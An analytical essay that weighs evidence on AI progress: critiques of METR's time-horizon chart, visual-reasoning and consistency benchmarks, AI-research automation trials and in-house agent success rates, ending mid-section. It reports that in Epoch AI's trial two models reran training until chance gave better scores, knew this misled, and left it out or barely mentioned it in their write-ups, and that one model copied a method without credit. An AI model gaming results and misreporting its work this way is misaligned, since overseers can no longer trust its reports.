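On METR's chart, the distance from 3 minutes to 30 is the same as from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two steps are equally hard for AI. They used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and methods from item-response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. These methods estimate each question's difficulty and each student's ability together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Nguyen and Fithian treated the models as students and the tasks as questions, and estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, using the time it takes humans as a guide.

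Nguyen and Fithian then looked at how difficulty for AI rises with human time. METR's formula assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They let the line bend and found it close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A typical 30-minute task in the suite is hardly more difficult for AI than a typical 2-minute one. Once a model can do 2-minute tasks, a little more ability lets it do 30-minute ones, so its horizon rises sharply. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain in ability.

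Part of the reason may be that people spend much of their time on short tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that this often took between a quarter and three-quarters of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. It makes the task longer for people without making it much harder for a model.

The bent line predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did, on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. The improvement came mostly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two lines gave nearly the same predictions. The finding therefore casts doubt on how much progress the chart's early climb represents, but it hardly affects the rise from one hour to 16 hours.

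Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, the rescaled estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart therefore seems to track a real improvement in ability, even where the minutes on its axis are misleading. Nobody knows whether the line stays straight for tasks longer than the suite's 30 hours. If it flattens again at a week, horizons could jump from a week to a month with little real progress. If it steepens, even a small increase in the horizon could require a lot of progress.

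*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, extends this doubt to every benchmark. It argues that a higher score is some evidence that one model is better than another, but can't show how much better. If so, there is no definite answer to whether AI progress is speeding up, because it depends on the scale. This objection applies less to time horizons than to most scores, since an hour of skilled work has a meaning and a price outside the test. When a time horizon doubles, the tasks represent twice as much human labour, whether or not each doubling is an equal step in ability.

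### Wide error ranges at the top

The estimates of the longest horizons are also the least certain. METR estimated 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5, with a 95% range from under 3 hours to over 12. Cotra noted that the range for Opus 4.6 went up to 66 hours.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* explains why 228 tasks aren't enough. The tasks a model passes about half the time determine its 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks of up to four minutes, so those tasks were almost no help in determining whether its horizon was 8 hours or 20. Only 31 tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them, so the other 26 lengths are estimates.

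With so few long tasks, the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. To show this, METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve slope more gently, so it fell to 80% at a shorter task length and to 50% at a longer one. The curve also fits the real results poorly. On tasks of 16 minutes to 1.1 hours, Opus 4.6 succeeded 94% of the time, while the formula above predicts 81% to 91%.

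Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert guesses are within a factor of four. In noisy data, the longest times are likely to be overestimates. A rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and puts its 80% horizon at 1 hour 16 minutes. METR stresses that this correction is uncertain.

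The corrected figures change the 50% time horizon more than they change predictions for specific tasks. They give a k of about 0.77 and a 49% chance of success on an eight-hour task, down from 56%. Because the curve is shallow near its middle, a small change in the success rate moves the horizon by hours. Predictions for task lengths that METR has tested are more trustworthy than the horizon.

### Estimating human time from model scores

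More long tasks would narrow the ranges, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Measuring a horizon of 272 hours would require tasks that each take one person almost seven weeks of full-time work.

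Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, propose a way to avoid most of this timing by working backwards from AI results. They also use item-response theory, in a version where the chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty b is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The number a measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

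Liu and colleagues estimated these numbers from pass-or-fail results on several benchmarks, then compared the difficulty of each of METR's 170 original tasks with its known human time. Human time rose by a factor of about 2.26 with each extra unit of difficulty, and difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. This relationship let them estimate human times for other benchmarks from AI results alone, including one of software repairs and one of cybersecurity challenges. On this scale, the frontier horizon doubles about every six months.

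This is only partly independent support for METR's trend, although Liu and colleagues describe it as independent. The conversion from difficulty to hours is based on METR's tasks, so any errors in the recorded human times for those tasks carry over. The conversion also assumes the line is straight, but Nguyen and Fithian found that it bends.

BRIDGE has a further weakness for judging whether AI is catching up on nearly every task. Suppose people can do a task in one minute but almost every model fails it. BRIDGE would rate the task as very difficult and so estimate that it takes a person many hours. On a benchmark where nobody has timed people, the method would hide the tasks that make AI's abilities uneven. It is more useful for filling in missing times on benchmarks like METR's, where mostly the same tasks are hard for people and models.

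### The case against the graph

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes further than the statistical criticisms and concludes that the chart's flaws can't be fixed. Most of the original tasks came from a collection called HCAST, whose human completion times are based on 286 successful attempts at 97 tasks, or about three per task. METR recruited the engineers who attempted them mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and paid them by the hour, with a bonus for finishing and another for being the fastest. Someone on $100 an hour who took five hours instead of four would earn $100 more and lose only a chance at the speed bonus.

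Witkin's best evidence that the human times are too long comes from METR itself. METR gave its recruits some real problems from its own code, and the engineers who maintained that code solved them 5 to 18 times faster. If the same held for long tasks, work that takes a recruit 27 hours would take an insider 1.5 to 5.4 hours.

METR agrees that people with more context would be faster, so it compares AI with a new employee. That seems fair for a company considering a freelancer for a separate job, but less fair for one that wants to replace the engineer who wrote the code. The evidence that hourly pay slowed anyone down is weaker, since Witkin infers the effect from the incentives and has no comparison with people who were paid differently.

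METR's main reply is that the trend would hold even if every measurement were wrong by a factor of ten. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so an error that large would delay a milestone by about a year at the recent pace, or about two years at the older one. A METR employee, speaking personally in a comment on *How to game the METR plot*, said that many curves other than the S-shaped one also fit the results reasonably well, and that all of them give exponential growth.

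Witkin answers that the errors needn't be the same for every task. If engineers with the right expertise would save far more time on long tasks than on short ones, the chart makes progress look faster than it is. For example, suppose one-hour tasks really take such engineers an hour, but 27-hour tasks take them only 9. Growth would still be exponential, but the increase since March 2025 would shrink from 4.75 doublings to 3.2, and the doubling time would rise from 4.2 months to 6.3.

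He also suspects that models had seen some of the tasks in training, since by his estimate about a third of the HCAST tasks have public solutions. METR checked for this in the newer suite, about 15% of which is public, by leaving out the public tasks. Most models' 50% horizons barely changed, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few AI research tasks on which it had done much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the scores are legitimate and that the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can change the result.

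Witkin also complains that METR's error ranges treat the human times as exact. When ErnestScribbler (2026) later added the uncertainty in those times, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the ranges for individual models widened by 14%, much less than Witkin expected. An error that affected every human time in the same direction could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

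Some corrections make AI look better. METR uses only the times of people who finished, but those who gave up would presumably have needed longer. Taking the failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Stronger engineers may also have attempted the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time. In that case, the long tasks would take an average engineer longer than METR's figures suggest, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows, the opposite of Witkin's conclusion. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias and has asked METR for the necessary data.

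## Which tasks remain and how fast they are being solved

Time horizons are measured mostly on software work, where AI is strong, so they leave out many of the things people still do better. Researchers have built separate tests for some of these. A low score on such a test could mean that companies haven't trained for the task yet and could soon raise the score, or that the task needs an ability that current methods develop only slowly. The change in scores from one model to the next is the best evidence for which explanation is right.

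### Reading a scene

Someone looking at a street can usually tell whether a car will fit between two parked ones, or why a person has stopped running after a bus. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 522 questions like these, 288 about images and 234 about videos. The viewer always has to infer something. In one image, it is a hidden label on a laboratory beaker, which can be worked out from the neighbouring labels because they go up in equal steps.

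Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and only 15% passed all three rounds of review. Reviewers dropped a question if it needed specialist knowledge, if zooming in was enough to answer it, or if they couldn't all agree on the answer. None of these rules depends on whether a model got the question wrong, which is an advantage over Humanity's Last Exam. But requiring agreement raises the human score, because it removes scenes that people interpret differently.

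People and models answered in their own words, and Claude Opus 5 marked the answers against a list of required points. Twenty annotators scored 93.1%. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the 25 models, at 53.6%, and 20 of them scored below 40%. With the pictures removed, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%, so the wording of the questions reveals little about the answers.

Guo and colleagues tested older models alongside newer ones, which gives some idea of how fast the gap is changing. The three versions of Claude Opus below all came out between February and October 2026.

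| Type of question | People | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past and future events | 97.0% | 27.1% | 31.3% | 44.0% | 58.2% |
| Physical and spatial | 94.9% | 26.5% | 35.0% | 44.9% | 53.6% |
| Social | 89.1% | 14.2% | 22.4% | 34.8% | 46.1% |
| Abstract patterns and consequences | 89.2% | 23.5% | 30.1% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| All questions | 93.1% | 23.5% | 30.5% | 44.6% | 53.6% |

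Opus almost doubled its overall score within eight months. The questions were new, so training on the test can't explain the gain, although some of the pictures came from the public web and may have been in the training data. Social questions were the weakest area for 21 of the 25 models, but Opus gained about as many points there as overall, as we'd expect if AI's worst gaps shrink along with the average gap.

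Other models fit that pattern less well. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 16.6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but only 9.1 points higher on social questions. Not every new version was clearly better. GPT-6 Sol scored about one point more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, scored slightly less than its predecessor.

### Why models misread pictures

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. In 53% of them the model had misread something visible, such as an object's size or the direction a person was facing. In another 41% it had failed to infer something out of sight, such as a motive or a hidden quantity. Faulty logic accounted for only 5%.

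This helps explain why longer reasoning brings limited gains on these questions. A model that misjudges the width of a parking space can reason correctly from that estimate and still give the wrong answer. Longer reasoning usually helped somewhat, but on questions about what had happened before a picture was taken, GPT-6 Astra's score fell 14 points when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from "high" to the next setting.

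Letting models crop, enlarge and re-examine the pictures helped more. On a subset of 388 questions, working as an agent raised Opus 5's score from 30.8% to 51.3%, and the best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, reached 59.3%. Opus 5's gain of about 20 points is large, although Guo and colleagues call the gains from agents modest. The improvement suggests that Opus 5 could see much of what it needed but had failed to look for it. However, it typically took 72 steps per question, and a car or a robot can't wait that long before each judgement.

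Tools hardly reduced one kind of error. When two objects overlap in a flat picture, models often assume they are also lined up in space, and enlarging the picture adds no information about depth. The agents made this mistake 101 times, compared with 102 for the same models without tools.

The depth errors seem to be the strongest evidence for a lasting limit, but models differ too much for such a limit to fully explain them. On questions about what is within reach, GPT-6 Astra scored 22% at its highest setting, while Opus 5.5, a weaker model overall, scored 59%. Both figures are rough because the benchmark has only a few dozen questions of this kind. Still, a limit shared by all current models should have lowered Opus 5.5's score too.

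AI already does better than people on some visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial judgements, such as which object is closer or how many objects are near another, and some questions require imagining a movement first. On real scenes, GPT-6 Astra beat the human participants in every category, including by 85.6% to 71.3% on questions about whether things were near each other. When a movement changed which object was in front, people were right only 54% of the time, and every wrong answer they gave would have been correct before the movement.

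People still outperformed all but specially trained models on simulated scenes, though the comparison is rough because people and models answered different sets of questions. But "visual perception" is evidently too broad a name for what AI lacks. Perhaps models judge distances well when asked to, but often fail to consider distance when it matters and the question doesn't mention it.

Humans no longer have a clear lead on SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning in text, about two years after its release in 2024. It has over 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of them trick questions. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. Nine people are too few for a two-point difference to mean much. The benchmark's makers have also crossed out a claim on their website that the people outperformed every model, including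 Claude Fable.

Researchers keep finding new visual tests on which people outperform models. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 questions that are easy for people but reveal consistent weaknesses in models. Such tests are useful for finding faults, but new ones can keep appearing even while models improve rapidly.

### Getting easy things right every time

A model that can do a task may still fail at it sometimes. Kelly and colleagues designed Humanity's First Exam to measure this. It has 544 short questions that should be easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each group as an original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout.

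The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given several tries, all five solved every group of question variations at least once. But their average fell to 85.8% when a group counted only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and all the variations. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Some of the smaller and cheaper models were far less reliable. For the worst of the 18 tested, the share of groups solved at least once was 80 percentage points higher than the share solved consistently.

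Each original question had to produce at least one mistake when five older models tried it four times each, so the exam's error rates are higher than they would be for easy questions in general. This is a much weaker filter than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. If all five models had a 97% chance of getting a question right on each try, and the tries were independent, the question would still have a 46% chance of producing a mistake in 20 tries and passing the filter.

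Small error rates matter because many jobs consist of a long series of steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 97% per step, a 20-step job succeeds about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰).

| Success on each step | 20 steps all succeed | 100 steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 54% | 5% |
| 98.5% | 74% | 22% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

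A rise from 97% to 99.9% on a benchmark looks tiny, but it makes an AI 19 times as likely to finish a 100-step job without a mistake. So AI could keep becoming much more useful after its scores on easy questions have almost stopped rising.

The calculation is too pessimistic for jobs where mistakes are harmless or easy to notice and undo. It also treats every step as equally risky, which matters when errors are concentrated in certain kinds of step. Suppose a model always succeeds on 85% of step types and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest, which again averages 97%. If each job repeats a single type of step 20 times, the model finishes 85% of jobs perfectly and almost none of the others. It would be safe to use for most jobs if someone knew which ones not to give it.

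People make mistakes too. The annotators who scored 93.1% on Guo and colleagues' questions would, by the same formula, answer 20 in a row correctly only 24% of the time. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that a majority of people can complete, which is a lower standard than getting every variation right on every try. A fair comparison would have the same people answer all four variations several times.

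Models are much less consistent on harder work. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models on programming tasks in unfamiliar code, with five runs per task. Of the 699 model-task combinations, only 26 earned full marks on all five runs, and 14 scored zero on all five. In the other 659, the model did part of the work or did it only some of the time. These figures reflect difficulty as well as inconsistency, because a model that misses the same requirement on every run also never earns full marks.

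The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, often failed on different tasks. Their scores differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, and Opus scored higher on eight of them. A company that used both and could tell which answer was better would get more reliable results than with either model alone, though not on every task. On the hardest task, all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7%.

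Inconsistency on easy questions looks more like a training problem than a missing ability, since the best models can solve every group in the First Exam. The answers are easy to mark, so companies could train for consistency if they made it a priority. Pictures may take longer than text. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, though that share depends partly on how many questions involve pictures, and extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols. The exam came out on 24 November 2026, so it is too early to know how fast scores will rise.

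### Judgement without quick feedback

The two positions differ most on work that no program can mark. METR's November 2026 tests, by Kinniment and colleagues, included two tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, summarising coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and that the models scored the arguments worse than people did.

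Models are improving at the first task. METR describes the designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year ago models were "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than actual usefulness, so a design can be competent without being one a researcher would want to run. Two verbal grades a year apart show that models have improved but give little indication of how fast. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

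Epoch AI tested a more measurable kind of open-ended work, inventing a better way to train language models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, were given this task. Each could use 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips but had no internet access. The experiment compared their methods with SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

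Sol's method initially appeared to achieve 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower, and after Epoch AI adjusted for this, the figure was 15%. Sol also seems to have copied the useful part of its method from older ones. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models exaggerated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their records show that they knew this would mislead. Fable 5 described the extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model it was training that happened to score well. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the extra runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Anyone who delegated research to these models would have to check all their work, which would use up much of the time saved.

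The comparison with SDPO may make the models look further behind than they are, because Epoch AI chose SDPO after it had worked, and many human research projects fail. A fairer comparison would be with several human teams that had the same task and budget and didn't know a good answer existed, since some of them might also have found nothing.

Implementing good ideas was also difficult. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging the source, but it still didn't match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results.

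### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents an even less well-defined job. They took the central research questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to produce a paper good enough for a top conference, with $3,000 to spend on using the model and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if they were reviewing submissions.

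The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the human researchers. But the agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. The reviewers gave the papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

According to their records, both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course afterwards, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, as instructed, but the reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. Human experts later made many of the same complaints. The agents mostly responded to the AI reviewers by adding caveats to the text instead of running better experiments.

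So AI systems could recognise many of the faults in this research, but the agents couldn't do much about them, which is a narrower weakness than a complete lack of judgement. Some of the other failures should be fairly easy to fix, because a program can check whether an agent has kept to a page limit or used its budget. Training an agent to know when to abandon a week's work and start again is harder, since the right answer may not be clear until much later.

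Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that one model or setup caused them. But the experiment covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Those biases might lower a good paper's score somewhat, but the list of specific faults makes it unlikely that they explain scores this low.

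An AI-written paper has done better elsewhere. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that a system called The AI Scientist produced a manuscript that passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major conference. This was an easier test, because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. Kirgis and colleagues add that in a 2025 trial of a version of the system, reviewers scored one of the three manuscripts they saw above the acceptance threshold. AI can write a paper that some reviewers accept, but in Kirgis and colleagues' trials it couldn't answer a research question to the satisfaction of people who had spent months on that question.

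### Physical work

The evidence on physical work is less direct, because none of these tests requires a machine to move anything. Guo and colleagues found that when models wrongly judged whether an action was possible, 62% of the errors came from misjudging size or fit. The figure was 56% for questions about whether something was within reach. A robot has to make such judgements before it picks up a box or carries a chair through a door.

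Housework also requires balance, touch and control of force, which questions about pictures can't measure. Better scores on visual tests would therefore remove only one of the obstacles to useful household robots.

A good test would give robots and people the same chores in homes that neither had seen before, and record how long each chore took, what got broken, and how often someone had to step in. A film of a robot doing a chore once doesn't show how often it fails, and a robot that has practised in one kitchen may do badly in another. Ege Erdil forecasts that robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027. This forecast is useful because anyone can check it with a stopwatch, but it covers only one chore.

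### Learning on the job

Measuring learning on the job takes even longer, because it requires tracking how performance changes over months. Suppose a new employee makes 20 mistakes in the first week and 10% fewer each week after that, while an AI system makes eight every week. A test lasting a day or a week would favor the AI, but the employee makes fewer mistakes from the tenth week on and fewer in total over 26 weeks, about 187 compared with the AI's 208.

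Most benchmarks are short tests that start each attempt afresh, so they can't measure whether a model has learned from the previous one. A proper comparison would put AI systems and new employees in the same job for several months, with the same access to notes and colleagues, and track the mistakes each group makes.

*Openhagen Worlds* (2026) gives some evidence on a simpler ability, keeping track of one's own findings during a single long task. In it, models run experiments in simulated scientific problems. The longest problems are no harder at each stage than the medium ones, but they have more stages, and the earliest records eventually drop out of the text the model can see. On one family of problems, a smaller model called Flash succeeded 96% of the time at medium length and 6% at the longest.

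A stronger model, Sol, came within about 10 percentage points of a reference solver across the benchmark's hardest tier, so memory within a task seems to be improving with better models. But an employee also remembers last month's tasks, and these results don't show that working on one problem helps a model do better on the next.

### How the gaps compare

| Gap | Latest result | Evidence of change |
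|---|---|---|
| Everyday reasoning in text | People no longer have a clear lead on SimpleBench | Closed in about two years |
| Reading a scene | 53.6% for the best model, 93.1% for people | Claude Opus rose from 23.5% to 44.6% during 2026 |
| Consistency on easy questions | 85.8% average for the five best models | One set of results, from November 2026 |
| Designing AI evaluations | "Borderline above the bar", but none useful | Up from "clearly below the bar" in a year |
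| Inventing a training method | At best 15% of the human method's gain | GPT-6 Astra scored higher but had probably seen the answer |
| Writing a research paper | 2/6 and 1/6 from expert reviewers | One round, with models that companies have since replaced |
| Physical work and months in one job | Outside all of these tests | None |

Among tasks with a good human baseline, AI trails humans most at reading a scene, but I expect fast progress there.

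The questions have agreed answers, so companies can train on similar ones, as they seem to have done with the ARC puzzles. If the best model improved as quickly as Claude Opus did, it would rise from 53.6% to the human score in about 15 months, by early 2028. This estimate is weak because it extends a straight line through only a few models' scores. If the best models still score below 70% at the end of 2027, there will be a stronger case that AI's abilities will stay uneven.

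The research results matter most for forecasts like Patel's, in which AI automates AI research and then fixes its other weaknesses. They are evidence that AI couldn't do that research alone in mid-2026. They are much weaker evidence about 2027 or 2028, because Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 have all had successors, and METR saw some improvement in judgement within a year.

Toner is right only if some of these gaps last for years after AI has mastered mathematics and code. No judgement task here has been tested for long enough to show that, and the one gap with a two-year record, on SimpleBench, has closed. But SimpleBench is a poor guide to research or management because its multiple-choice answers are easy to mark. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. If the original researchers give these models higher grades, that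 would be better evidence that AI is catching up on judgement than another record score in mathematics.

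## How far test results carry over to real work

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers a broad range of work, whereas tests of research or vision each cover one kind in depth. The team, at the research group MIT FutureTech, took 6,648 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They gave each of over 12,000 realistic examples of these tasks to five AI models from a pool of 41, and asked people with experience of the job to grade the answers.

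### Ordinary tasks, graded by people who do them

The title contrasts two ways AI might take over work. In the "crashing wave" picture, a model nearly always succeeds at tasks below a certain length and nearly always fails at longer ones. Each new model raises that limit, so people whose tasks are just above it can go from safe to replaceable in a few months. In the "rising tide" picture, length matters much less, and each new model does somewhat better at everything.

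Graders took a manager's point of view and scored each answer from 1 to 9. Answers scoring 1 to 3 needed substantial or complete rework, those scoring 4 to 6 were useful after editing, and those scoring 7 to 9 were usable as is.

| Standard met without any editing | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Good enough to use (7 or higher) | 60% |
| At least as good as an average worker's (8 or higher) | 49.7% |
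| Better than an average worker's (9) | 27% |

More than four in five of the usable answers were at least as good as an average worker's. The models date from 2023 to 2025 and include small ones as well as the best of their time, so today's frontier models would presumably score higher.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI progress at work looks like a rising tide. Making a task ten times as long lowered the chance of a usable answer by only 6.6 percentage points, from 60% to about 53%. Success on METR's software tasks falls about four times as steeply, which would take it from 60% to about 34% for the same increase in length. Errors in the graders' estimates of how long tasks take could explain the difference only if those estimates were off by a typical factor of 5.5. The team suspects the kind of work matters more, since METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers and office tasks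 often don't.

Newer models improved on short and long tasks by similar amounts. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Across all task lengths, success rates rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year.

Progress looks much faster when the same data are used to measure the length of tasks a model can do. Success rates fall so slowly as tasks get longer that a model that improves from 60% to 70% at one length can also reach 60% on tasks about 43 times as long. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the task length models can handle at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's latest rate. They prefer to report the change in success rates because, if success barely fell with length, even a trivial improvement would produce an enormous jump in task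 length.

These results support the view that AI is catching up broadly. Success rates differed surprisingly little between types of job, from 49.8% in law to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair. The rate in computing and mathematics, where AI does best on benchmarks, was 55.6%, below the overall average.

But GPT-4 had first removed the O*NET tasks on which it predicted a language model would save less than 10% of the time. The 69% therefore covers the parts of a repairer's job that involve text, not the repair itself. Each example also came with all the information needed to do it. An employee often has to find that information first, by opening files or asking colleagues, which Toner considers one of the hardest parts of a job for AI to learn. And the graders compared the answers with their idea of an average worker's output, so nobody knows how often a real worker's answer would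 have earned a 7.

Mertens and colleagues expect that, if the trend continues, the best models will give usable answers on 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030, and better-than-average answers on 78% to 91%. They call this a particularly fast scenario, because companies may not be able to keep increasing computing power at the same rate. Even this scenario would fall short of Patel's forecast that AI will match the best experts by 2030, since a 9 on this scale only means better than the average worker.

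### What AI companies see in their own offices

AI companies have better evidence on real work because their researchers give agents tasks they actually need done. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of tasks OpenAI's agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those estimated to take four to eight hours.

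OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which could bias the comparison in either direction. People who come to trust an agent may give it harder work, which hides some of its improvement. They may also learn which requests it always gets wrong and stop making them, which makes it look better than it is.

Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but 25% of the time when they wrote the code that runs a finished model and serves it to users. The other 75% includes any task that an agent finished after a single hint from a researcher, so *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) goes too far in describing agents as failing 75% of the tasks.

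Such help is common. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. Researchers also seldom used agents for high-level planning, yet they seem to value them highly. In a survey that posed a hypothetical choice, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. An agent can be very valuable to someone who is there to correct it, even if it would be a poor replacement for that person.

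The share of code that AI writes gives little idea of how much work it finishes alone. According to Google DeepMind figures reported in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

### Naam's comparison

The futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam uses these company data to argue against forecasts that extend METR's trend. He used scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks to estimate METR time horizons for the models that OpenAI and Google use in-house, then compared the estimates with the length of real tasks those models complete inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. AI 2027, a scenario from Kokotajlo's group, overshot OpenAI's real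 horizon by a factor of 111 and Google's by a factor of 114.

Naam also estimates that the best model in existence on 1 September would have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's measure. By his estimate, that is 133 times OpenAI's real horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. He says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

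OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Fitting METR's S-shaped curve to the rates at the two task lengths, assuming typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. These results are close to Naam's figure and consistent with his claim of slow growth. But the 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months. METR's 50% horizon for the best public models, 27 hours, is about 12 times the October figure. The calculation fits each curve to only two points, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks it uses. Still, it suggests that agents are getting better at longer tasks much faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones, and that Naam's conclusion depends heavily on his choice of 80%.

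In an addendum, Naam lists three objections that critics have raised. One is that Epoch AI's index may be a poor basis for estimating a time horizon. This is a fair objection to the exact ratios, since METR's own range for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of about 12 and converting from another index adds further error. But such error probably can't account for a 33-fold gap by itself.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. Naam replies that outsiders can't check because Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, an omission he considers irresponsible. A lead for Anthropic wouldn't change the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare OpenAI's and Google's models with their own benchmark scores. It would matter more for the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best model from any company.

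The third objection, that some delegated tasks are impossible, is more serious. Benchmark makers try to remove impossible tasks, but researchers often have to try an idea to find out whether it works. Suppose 15% of the tasks that researchers delegate are impossible. An agent would then have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. On a curve with the same slope as Opus 4.6's, requiring 94% instead of 80% cuts the horizon to a tenth of its length. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore explain much of Naam's gap without any weakness in the agents.

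Differences in how people estimate the time tasks take humans could explain more of it. METR times skilled people who are new to the code, and they can take many times as long as the engineers who maintain it. If OpenAI's estimates are based on its own researchers, a task that takes them four hours might take one of METR's newcomers days.

Naam is right that nobody should read METR's horizon as the length of job an agent can reliably do in a company without supervision. His comparison is weaker evidence that METR has overestimated what AI can do on clearly specified tasks. A better test would be to give human researchers a sample of OpenAI's delegated tasks, with the same instructions the agents got and no chance to ask questions, and count how many they finish.

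### Why one slow step limits the whole job

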